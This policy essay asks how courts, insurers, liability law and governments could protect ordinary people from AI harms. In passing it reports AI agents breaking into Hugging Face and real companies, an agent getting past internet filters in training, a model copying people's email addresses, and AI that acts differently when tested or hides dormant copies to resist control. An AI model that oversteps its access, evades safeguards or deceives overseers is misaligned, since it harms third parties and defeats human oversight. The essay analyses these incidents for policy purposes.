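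The objection is that everyone else gets the model too. Özcan and colleagues stress that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Criminals can remove its safeguards, and even well-meaning users can weaken them by accident when they adapt it. Licence terms do little to stop criminals, who will ignore them. Özcan and colleagues therefore propose releasing models in tiers, with wider access only after a developer has shown that it is safe. That depends on proper testing beforehand, which governments could make compulsory.

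For most ordinary software and advice, wide access seems the better choice, because the possible harm is small and many people benefit. The case for restriction is much stronger for a model that can break into hospital computer systems on its own, at least until most hospitals have patched them. A short delay in releasing such a model would hold defenders back somewhat, but a mistaken release couldn't be undone.

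Permanence also helps people who depend on a model. In June 2026, the United States suspended foreign users' access to Anthropic models. A clinic abroad that relied on one of them for its security would have lost that protection, while attackers could have kept using any model they had already downloaded. Buying from a second American company would not remove the risk, because the same government could suspend that service too.

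A foreign government that can switch off a health service's AI model dominates that service in Pettit's sense, however good its reasons for switching the model off. An open-weight model on the health service's own machines would be weaker, but a foreign government could not switch it off. Keeping one in reserve seems sensible for any country without its own AI developers, though it would work only if staff had already practised with it.

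### Should the bank have the agent instead?

The pensioner does not need to find flaws in her browser if Mozilla finds them for her. Once installed, one repair protects millions of people, including those who have never heard of the flaw. Similarly, a bank can see that many customers are sending payments to the same suspicious account, whereas her own agent would see only her payment. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. This is a single case reported by the model's maker, but the customer was in much the same position as the pensioner and needed no AI of their own.

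Pooled defence is also easier to pay for. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months for groups such as local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks and non-profit organisations. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes another part of the programme, in which security companies build OpenAI's models into products that their customers already use. A clinic could be better protected this way without hiring an AI specialist. However, a clinic that relies on the six-month subsidy would lose access when it ends if it cannot afford the full price.

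For crime and accidents, strengthening banks, software makers and public services would probably protect her better than giving her a stronger personal agent. Her own agent could still help with things those organizations cannot see. For instance, it could pause a suspicious call, which might help because AI's persuasive advantage in the Oxford and AISI experiments depended largely on speed. It could also refuse to send money until she had spoken to her real grandson on a number she already had.

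The weakness of pooled defence is that the defenders have their own interests. British payment firms worked harder to stop fraud once they had to pay for it, but no similar rule gives the pensioner's insurer a reason to protect her from its own prices. A bank may also block an honest payment because it loses little by doing so. If her government runs the national system for detecting fraud, the interior ministry could use the same records to watch her nephew.

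To protect herself from the insurer, she needs an agent that works for her and is about as capable as the insurer's. She could share one with other customers through a consumer association. It could compare thousands of renewal letters, notice that loyal customers pay more, and threaten to move them all to a competitor. Sharing an agent would also bring the two sides closer to the equal size that Christiano's assumption requires. She would have to be sure that neither the association nor the company whose model it used was taking a commission from the insurer.

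Such an association could not bargain with the ministry, which can take away her pension and shut the association down. Encryption might hide her nephew's messages, but the state would still know where her pension was paid.

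## Can courts make developers and users pay for the harm?

The pensioner's consumer association can bargain only with companies that want her business, but she can sue even a developer or operator that doesn't. If an overseas company's agent destroyed her clinic's records, she could ask a court to make the company pay for the harm her two-month wait caused. Companies that expect such lawsuits also have a reason to prevent accidents.

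To win in court, a person injured by an AI agent would have to find out who ran it, show that someone was careless or that the system was defective, and prove that the carelessness or defect caused her injury. She would then have to collect the money.

### Finding out who ran the agent

Unless the operator comes forward, the pensioner's clinic may have only a log of unfamiliar connections.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household in 2030 that asks an AI assistant to speed up its internet. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, the remaining systems all report that they followed instructions, and nobody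 recognises the agent that approved the connection.

Arbel and colleagues think the law will need two kinds of identification for AI, because agents increasingly make decisions that no human reviews. "Thin" identification ties an AI's action to a responsible human, much as banks must check who their customers are. "Thick" identification distinguishes AI agents by their goals, so that a penalty falls on the agent that caused the harm.

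Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. An agent could act for it only with a secure digital certificate, which a victim could trace to the owners. They also expect the agents in charge to avoid causing harm, because paying damages would use up money and compute the agents need for their own goals.

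That last prediction is speculative, but thin identification would be enough for the pensioner, who mostly needs to find a human or company with money to sue. A criminal would not register his agents, although banks and websites could refuse to deal with unregistered ones. An owner might also put a risky agent in an A-corp with almost no assets, so that even victims who knew whom to sue could collect almost nothing.

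### What negligence and strict liability each encourage

Under the law of negligence, a person who causes harm pays only if they were careless. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand reasoned that someone is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident without it and *L* the loss. A claimant against Anthropic could point to the replays in which an explicit prohibition stopped Claude Opus 4.7 from attacking a real company, since writing that instruction would have cost almost nothing. Usually, though, only the developer has such evidence.

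Under strict liability, a person who causes harm must pay for it even if they were not careless. The claimant still has to prove what caused the harm and, in a product claim, that the product was defective.

The two rules give a developer different incentives. Suppose an agent would cause £10 million of damage a year, and a secure test environment costing £3 million would cut this to £2 million. Under a negligence rule, the developer would build the environment to avoid owing £10 million, and the victims would bear the remaining £2 million. Under strict liability, the developer would also build the environment, but it would have to pay the victims the £2 million.

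If the agent earned £4 million a year before these costs, the developer would make £1 million under negligence and lose £1 million under strict liability. Only strict liability would give the developer a reason to stop running an agent that does more harm than good even when everyone is careful. It would also give the developer a reason to take precautions that no court would have thought to require.

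### The new European rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) imposes strict liability for defective products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that software now counts as a product however it reaches the customer, including through the cloud, and that the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect.

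A claimant who shows that her case is plausible may ask the court to make the company disclose evidence. According to Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act*, a German court could order a company to hand over design and test records and to compile new documents from its data, but only after the claimant had sued.

Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, describe several presumptions that would help someone who cannot examine an AI system herself. Unless the company proves otherwise, a court may presume:

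- that the product was defective, if it obviously malfunctioned during reasonably foreseeable use
- that the defect caused the damage, if that kind of damage typically follows from it
- either of these, if proof is excessively difficult for technical reasons and the claimant shows that the point is likely.

A company that fails to disclose evidence also risks a presumption that its product was defective.

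Developers may still avoid paying under the "development risk" defence, which applies if scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect. AI developers often can't predict how a model will behave, so they will probably try this defence. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes that the test is objective and can cover the whole period in which the product is under the manufacturer's control. A developer that could have found the problem after release would therefore struggle to use the defence. Finland's draft law does not allow it at all.

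The larger limitation is that the directive covers only some kinds of loss. Individuals can claim for death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property or data that they don't use only for work. Purely financial losses, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not qualify on their own. Even if the pensioner lived in the EU, she could not use the directive to recover her stolen savings, her inflated insurance premium or her lost bookkeeping income. The 433 people whose email addresses Claude copied could not claim for the loss of privacy either.

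She has a stronger claim for her delayed operation, if a doctor can show that waiting made her condition worse. But a research agent that a developer tests only on its own premises abroad is probably neither on the European market nor in service there, so the directive may not cover it. She might do better to sue the company that made the clinic's software, if a security flaw let the agent in. Legal 500 reports that a manufacturer's liability is not reduced when a hacker exploits the flaw.

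Member states had to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. About four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having done so. Another twelve had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. Eversheds Sutherland later counted only Hungary and Croatia, but Reed Smith gives the date and number of Lithuania's act, so its count is more likely to be right. Other states may have finished since. Ireland had not published a draft when Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) appeared on 4 December.

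Delay matters because a person generally can't rely directly on a directive when suing a private company. Until her country implements the directive, its old law still applies, and judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

The European Commission also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier to prove that someone's carelessness with an AI system caused harm. It formally withdrew the proposal in late 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*), so national law decides most claims based on carelessness. Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* describes an Italian decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that gives people harmed by AI access to evidence, a presumption about the cause and a right to claim directly from the defendant's liability insurer.

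### Cases in American courts

American courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over her son's suicide, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her claims about the chatbot's design proceed. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says the judge held that the chatbot was a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* treats the question as open. These readings may be compatible. According to Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*, the judge accepted product claims about features such as missing age checks, rather than about the ideas in the chatbot's messages. The case settled before the mother had to prove her claims.

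A San Francisco court is handling twelve cases against OpenAI together. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight of them, five of which concern deaths. Most of the twelve are about people who used ChatGPT themselves. Claims by a user's victims are more relevant to someone who never chose the system.

One such victim was Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself. Her estate claims that ChatGPT fed his delusions about her. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge allowed a separate suit by the son's estate to continue alongside hers. In another case, a woman says she warned OpenAI that her former partner was using ChatGPT to harass her. According to the complaint quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against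 OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), the company promised "appropriate action" and then did nothing.

The largest group of claims concerns the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an 18-year-old killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of violent conversations, but it did not tell the police, and she opened another. Families, survivors, the provincial government and the school district have brought 41 suits, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that two employees thought the threat was credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold for doing so. In a statement reported in NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), it also denies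 that public relations played any part in the decision.

OpenAI disputes nearly every step of these claims. It argues that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, that the conversations are protected speech, and that it has no duty to protect strangers from a user. California's courts have required psychotherapists since 1976 to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens, but OpenAI says it is not a licensed psychotherapist. It also says none of the shooter's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. The families could answer that a call to the police might have prevented the attack even if nobody knew the target, but they would have to persuade a jury that the call probably would have prevented it.

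Causation is hardest to prove when a human commits a crime between the developer's mistake and the victim's injury. The pensioner's case against the agent's developer would be simpler in that respect, because no criminal chose to attack her clinic. The developer could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack, or that her operation would have been late anyway.

The Tumbler Ridge cases also show how a lawsuit can make evidence public. OpenAI tried to keep the shooter's chat logs secret, but the judge ordered most of them unsealed on 8 December (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*). In Florida, OpenAI is fighting similar suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The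 plaintiffs amended their claims, and on 25 November OpenAI was again asking for dismissal (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

State governments can sue even if the victims don't know who harmed them. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general announced on 14 October, mainly over statements that ChatGPT was safe. Iowa added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, and its case is the closest of these to the break-in at Hugging Face.

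None of these suits against AI companies appears to have reached a verdict. The best sign for claimants comes from a social media case. In June 2026, a California judge upheld a jury's award of millions of dollars against Meta and YouTube for harming a child. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* explains that the judge distinguished harm caused by the platforms' design from harm caused by what other people posted. Meta expects to win on appeal.

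Congress has several proposals but appears to have passed none. The bipartisan AI LEAD Act would apply product liability to AI (McCarty, 2026, *New legislation would apply product liability principles to AI*). After the Hugging Face attack, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models (Grande, 2026, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Senator Josh Hawley promised a bill, but he was at odds with much of his party and the White House (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*). In October, a House Democrat proposed another draft that would make it easier to sue developers (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

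A different Senate draft would create a duty of care for AI companies but override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Most of the suits described above rest on state law, so if the override covered ordinary injury claims, victims could lose more than they gained from the new duty.

### Suing across a border

OpenAI has asked the California court to send the Tumbler Ridge cases to British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. It argues that local jurors are best suited to judge the local issues (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The judge scheduled a hearing for 17 December. The location matters partly because Canada caps damages for pain and suffering, while American juries can award far more.

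The pensioner would have a similar choice. Her own courts are nearby and use her language, but a foreign developer may own nothing they can seize. She would then have to take their judgment to a court in a place where the developer keeps its money. California's courts usually enforce foreign money judgments if the first court had authority over the defendant and treated both sides fairly, but she would have to pay a second set of lawyers.

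Mondaq's *Navigating The Evolving Product Liability Landscape* lists whom a claimant can sue under the new EU directive if the manufacturer is out of reach: first the importer, then its authorised representative, the company that stores and ships the product, and finally the distributor. This works well for physical products, but a cloud service may have no importer or warehouse, so the claimant would need the developer to have appointed a representative in the EU.

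### When the harm is larger than the company

A defendant is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court would award. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 why this weakens deterrence. If a company has assets *A* and runs a yearly probability *p* of causing harm *H*, then

expected harm = *p* × *H*, but expected liability = *p* × the smaller of *A* and *H*.

If a company worth $20 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm, the expected harm is 0.01 × $500 billion, or $5 billion a year. The company can lose only what it has, so its expected liability is 0.01 × $20 billion, or $0.2 billion a year, which is 4% of the expected harm.

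Suppose a precaution costing $1 billion a year would halve the risk. It would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm but save the company only $0.1 billion, so an owner who cared only about money would refuse to pay for it. Changing the rule from negligence to strict liability would not help, and could make things slightly worse. If the precaution cost $0.15 billion, a company under strict liability would still refuse, because it would save only $0.1 billion. Under negligence, the company would pay, because taking the precaution would free it from liability altogether and save it $0.2 billion.

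The largest AI developers are worth much more than $20 billion, which narrows the gap. But their value depends on future profits and could collapse after a disaster, before any victim was paid. The gap is wider for a start-up that adapts an open-weight model, or for a subsidiary that its parent company set up to hold the risk.

### Making someone else stand behind the company

Governments could require developers to buy insurance, as many do with drivers. If an insurer covered the remaining $480 billion in the example, it would have to charge at least $4.8 billion a year. The company would then bear the full expected cost of its risk, and the insurer would have a reason to lower the premium if the company took precautions.

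No insurer could sell that policy today. The broker Aon estimated that the world's reinsurers had about $715 billion of capital at the end of 2024, and they also need it to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. With a more realistic $50 billion of cover, the company and its insurer together would bear $0.7 billion of the $5 billion expected harm. A premium also improves safety only if the insurer can tell a safe developer from a reckless one. Moody's suggests that insurers know how to handle technologies that spread slowly while evidence about their dangers builds up. If AI changes faster than that, insurers will learn little from past claims.

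Insurers are already moving to exclude some AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley were asking regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities, though AIG said it had no plans at that point to use the exclusions. A few insurers sell special policies for AI failures. A small firm that relies on an ordinary policy may have no cover when its agent injures someone, and may be unable to pay the victim itself.

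Nuclear power shows how an industry can share a risk that no single company could insure. Under the American system, which dates from 1957, a reactor's owner carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. Together these sources provide about $16 billion. Beyond that, the companies owe nothing more and Congress has to decide what to do.

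Pooling gives each company a reason to care about its competitors' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American reactor owners set up a body to inspect one another's plants. AI developers might do the same, but a pool of ten companies contributing $5 billion each would cover only a tenth of a $500 billion disaster. Reactors are also easy to count, whereas anyone with enough hardware could run an open-weight model without joining the pool.

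Japan did not cap the liability of its nuclear operators, but this did not ensure that they could pay for an accident. When the Fukushima plant failed in 2011, its owner, TEPCO, had the required insurance of ¥120 billion. Compensation has since passed ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times as much, and TEPCO has been able to pay it only with government support.

### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed another approach for catastrophes too large for a company to pay for. When a company's AI system causes a smaller accident that shows the company was risking such a catastrophe, courts could make it pay punitive damages, which are extra sums on top of compensation. Courts normally award these for malicious or reckless behaviour, but Weil would allow them without proof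 of either.

In the example above, the company avoids paying for $4.8 billion of expected harm each year. If its systems had a 60% yearly chance of a revealing near miss, damages of $8 billion per near miss would make up the difference, since 0.6 × $8 billion is $4.8 billion. The company could pay that. But if the chance were only 10%, the award would have to be $48 billion, more than the company is worth. With these numbers, the idea works fully only if the yearly chance of a near miss is at least 24%.

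The incidents of 2026 look like the kind Weil had in mind. The direct damage was small, so ordinary compensation would be small, but agents had ignored signs that their targets were real. A court would still have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, and an estimate of 0.1% instead of 1% would cut the award by 90%. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and that juries may not use them to punish harm to people outside the case. In an earlier case it considered potential harm, so Weil's proposal may not be hopeless. But judges would have to stretch the existing rules a long way.

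### Too much deterrence, or too late?

Developers object that liability would discourage useful work. A company that sells a medical AI system receives only part of the benefit to patients, but under strict liability it would pay for all the harm. The history of vaccines gives this objection some support. After a wave of lawsuits in the early 1980s, most American makers of the whooping cough vaccine left the market, and Congress moved most claims to a no-fault fund.

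The usual reply is that the harm costs somebody money whichever rule applies, and without liability the injured person pays. A government that wants more of a useful product can subsidise it openly and keep liability in place, so that developers still have a reason to make it safe. This reply is convincing for a hospital's diagnostic system, and more so for an agent that breaks into strangers' computers, since the strangers get no benefit from the agent. It is less convincing for small developers, because they may be unable to afford compulsory insurance, which would leave the market to a few large companies.

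Liability may also discourage companies from finding and disclosing attacks. Each attack that Anthropic found in its own records and disclosed could help someone sue it, so a company's lawyers might advise against looking for them. Lower damages for companies that report promptly would reduce the problem, as would a legal duty to report, if an inspector could check that companies comply.

The other main objection is that courts act after the harm, which is useless if the harm is permanent. The reply is that the threat of being sued deters harm beforehand, just as the threat of a fine makes a driver slow down. This works only if the developer believes that it will survive to be sued and that a court will still be able to make it pay. Weil's near-miss damages avoid some of this difficulty because the developer would owe them before the catastrophe. They do nothing about a system whose first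 serious failure is the catastrophe itself, so someone would have to stop such a system before it fails.

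## Can a government stop a dangerous system before it reaches people?

A US government order has already taken AI models out of use worldwide. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, and the public did not regain access to Fable 5 until 30 June. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) traces the order to security researchers at Amazon, who had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards about a day earlier.

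A government can therefore act very quickly against a company on its own territory, but it is less clear whether it can stop the right model at the right time. The public was already using Fable 5 when the order came. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the danger, and Rasser could not establish whether any third party had confirmed Amazon's claim. If officials had known more before the release, they might have been able to choose a milder measure than a worldwide shutdown.

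### What officials need to know, and who can tell them

A government could step in at several points between the start of a model's training and its withdrawal. Officials need different information at each point, and most of it comes from the developer.

| Point of action | What officials must know | Who can tell them |
|---|---|---|
| Large training run | Who is using how much compute, and where | Developer, data centre owner, chip seller |
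| Testing | What the model can do, and what it tends to do | Developer, government testers, outside evaluators |
| Licensing | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Applicant, checked by the authority's own experts |
| Independent audit | Whether the company follows its safety plan, and whether the plan is good enough | Auditors with access to records and staff |
| Customer checks | Who is renting chips or using dangerous functions | Cloud companies and developers |
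| Incident reporting | What went wrong, and whom it affected | Developers, their employees, victims |
| Restriction or withdrawal | How urgent the danger is, and where copies are running | All of the above |

Training a leading model takes so much compute that it is hard to hide. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, repeat a common argument that governments can detect compute, measure it and deny people access to it. A standard estimate for a language model is

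training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and the tokens are those in the training text. A model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens, needs 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³), or 9 × 10²⁵ operations. That is nine times the European Union's threshold for its strictest duties, 10²⁵, but just below California's threshold of 10²⁶. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy 30,000 chips for about 96 days. The data centre's owner would notice that even if the developer reported nothing.

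Compute measures effort, though, and a model can become more dangerous without using more compute. Simons and colleagues also point out that companies can build agents from existing models without a large training run of their own, so a rule about training would not cover those agents.

A government can test the model itself. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, tests models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons under voluntary agreements with developers, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. These tests are better at showing what a model can do than at catching what it does rarely. Suppose an agent attacks an outsider in one of every 10,000 tasks. A tester who gives it 1,000 tasks has a 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ chance, or about 90%, of seeing no attack. If customers then give it a million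 tasks a day, it will attack about 100 times a day. A model may also behave differently when it identifies a situation as a test.

Under a licensing system, a developer may not release a model until the authority approves it, so officials need an agreed standard for what is safe enough. The former White House adviser Dean Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, doubts that a single licensing body could understand every risk of a technology with so many uses. According to *What Should Be Done*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in June, the administration had in effect begun licensing models when neither the companies nor the officials knew what the requirements were. CAISI's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of that period.

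Officials could publish the standard and keep the tests secret. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, De Mooy (2026) notes that export rules have long worked this way, with public limits such as the length of an encryption key. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a public hazard scale like those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, with stronger safeguards required at each higher level.

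An American licensing law would also face a constitutional challenge. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment's protection of free speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights (its trained parameters). They still regard a restriction on releasing an open model as a prior restraint, a ban on expression before it happens, which American courts seldom accept.

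Auditors can check whether a company follows its own safety plan, and they can separately check whether the plan is good enough, since a company could faithfully follow a poor one. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the US House in July, separates these checks. Large developers would have a yearly audit of whether they follow their plans, according to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. Only the very largest would also have to pay a licensed outside body to judge whether the plan keeps catastrophic risk acceptably low.

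In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) propose constraints on development and deployment that outsiders can verify, report and audit independently. Unlike a promise to develop AI responsibly, a limit on compute or on which employees may run an unreleased model could meet that test because it leaves records.

Customer checks are less developed, and the newest ones mainly concern China. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centres (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The chipmaker Nvidia has also begun requiring some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are. Neither measure would identify the man who phones the pensioner. If he runs an open-weight model on his own computer, no supplier can check him.

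The same problem limits orders to withdraw a model, because they work only while the developer controls access to it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adds that an AI system resisting human control might leave dormant copies on other machines, which officials would have to find and remove before lifting emergency restrictions. He recommends preparing automatic "circuit-breakers", like the rules that halt trading when a stock market crashes.

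### The rules in December 2026

The European Union has the strongest powers on paper. American states mostly require transparency, and the federal government relies on arrangements with no basis in statute.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it asks of developers | What backs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; the European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | Documentation for general-purpose models; risk assessment and security for the most capable | Fines, and orders to restrict or recall a model |
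| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; audits begin in 2028 | Yearly independent audit of compliance | An outside check on the company's own account |
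| US Executive Order 14409 | Issued in June 2026 | Give the government access up to 30 days before release | Informal pressure |
| White House Accord | Signed on 29 September 2026 | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | Nothing legally binding |

The European Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, test the model, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, and providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the rules.

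California's fines are much smaller. If a developer would lose $100 million by delaying a model's release for a month, it would not wait just to avoid a single $1 million fine. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer that does the paperwork can generally release its model without anyone's permission. The paperwork is still useful because prosecutors and journalists can compare what the company did with what it promised in writing. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California applies its law to affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad.

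The federal testing system is harder to assess. The executive order required a group led by the National Security Agency to write the framework for early access, and De Mooy reports that the White House decided to keep it secret. In mid-October, Conner (2026) found in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. But the system has probably already had practical effects. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected customers for two weeks during the summer, reportedly under pressure from the White House.

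The White House Accord is voluntary. Six AI and chip companies signed it, and the table lists its main contents as reported by the Associated Press. Tam's *United States* contrasts such voluntary measures with several bipartisan bills in Congress that would require audits, incident reports and ways to shut down dangerous systems. None has become law.

### Who gets to make the rules?

For a year, the Trump administration has tried to override, or pre-empt, state AI laws. An executive order in December 2025 created a group of government lawyers to challenge these laws in court. Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reports that in March the administration proposed that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, argues that only Congress can override state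 laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado weakened its own AI law in May before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it, so pressure alone may have been enough to change the law there.

The November elections changed the outlook for federal AI legislation. The FRONTIER Act originally barred states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum, so more protective state laws would survive. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. But overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67 votes, as Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Even with every Democrat,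 an override would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin thinks narrower measures, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection, might attract that many.

Companies reasonably complain about having to follow many different state laws. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI*, calls this patchwork costly and confusing and wants one federal law instead. A good federal law could protect people better than 50 uneven ones. But overriding state laws with weak federal rules would leave people worse off than now, and even a temporary override could last too long. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a proposed three-year freeze on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in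 AI".

### Models that nobody has released

Many of these rules take effect when a developer sells or publishes a model. Unreleased research models carried out one of the Anthropic break-ins and most of the attack on Hugging Face. Requiring a licence for release would not have stopped either incident, because neither developer was applying to release anything.

The EU AI Act largely excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The Act does require companies to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that the definition of a serious incident suits finished AI systems better than the models behind them, so a cyberattack that causes no physical damage may fall outside it. The European Commission has tried to close this gap with guidelines that count serious cybersecurity breaches related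 to a model as serious incidents. A company could still argue in court that guidelines cannot add to the Act.

California requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of a model, and to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments. But developers write these assessments themselves, and the law defines reportable incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI might not have had to report it.

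Several proposals would make the rules apply earlier. Under the FRONTIER Act, the outside bodies that judge the largest developers' safety plans would also consider how the companies use models internally. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants confidential quarterly reports on how far each company has automated its own research, with any major change reported within four business days. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline on 30 November that goes further. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, developers would have to assess the risks before training or internally deploying an advanced model. They might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.

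The waiting period depends on a definition nobody has agreed on. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a company that uses a coding agent to improve its training software is already building a successor with AI. If it is, the rule would cover much of the ordinary work at every developer. If it isn't, a company could divide a large project into small improvements, none of which would trigger the waiting period. Lorica describes himself as cautious about new regulation, but he finds it more practical to require an evaluation before a company uses AI this way, provided somebody can settle who sets the criteria.

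### What made developers pause?

Developers have stopped some dangerous work without being ordered to. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August after the attack on Hugging Face. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent got past internet filters during a training run and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI ended that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, but the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. Amodei said in November that the company had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

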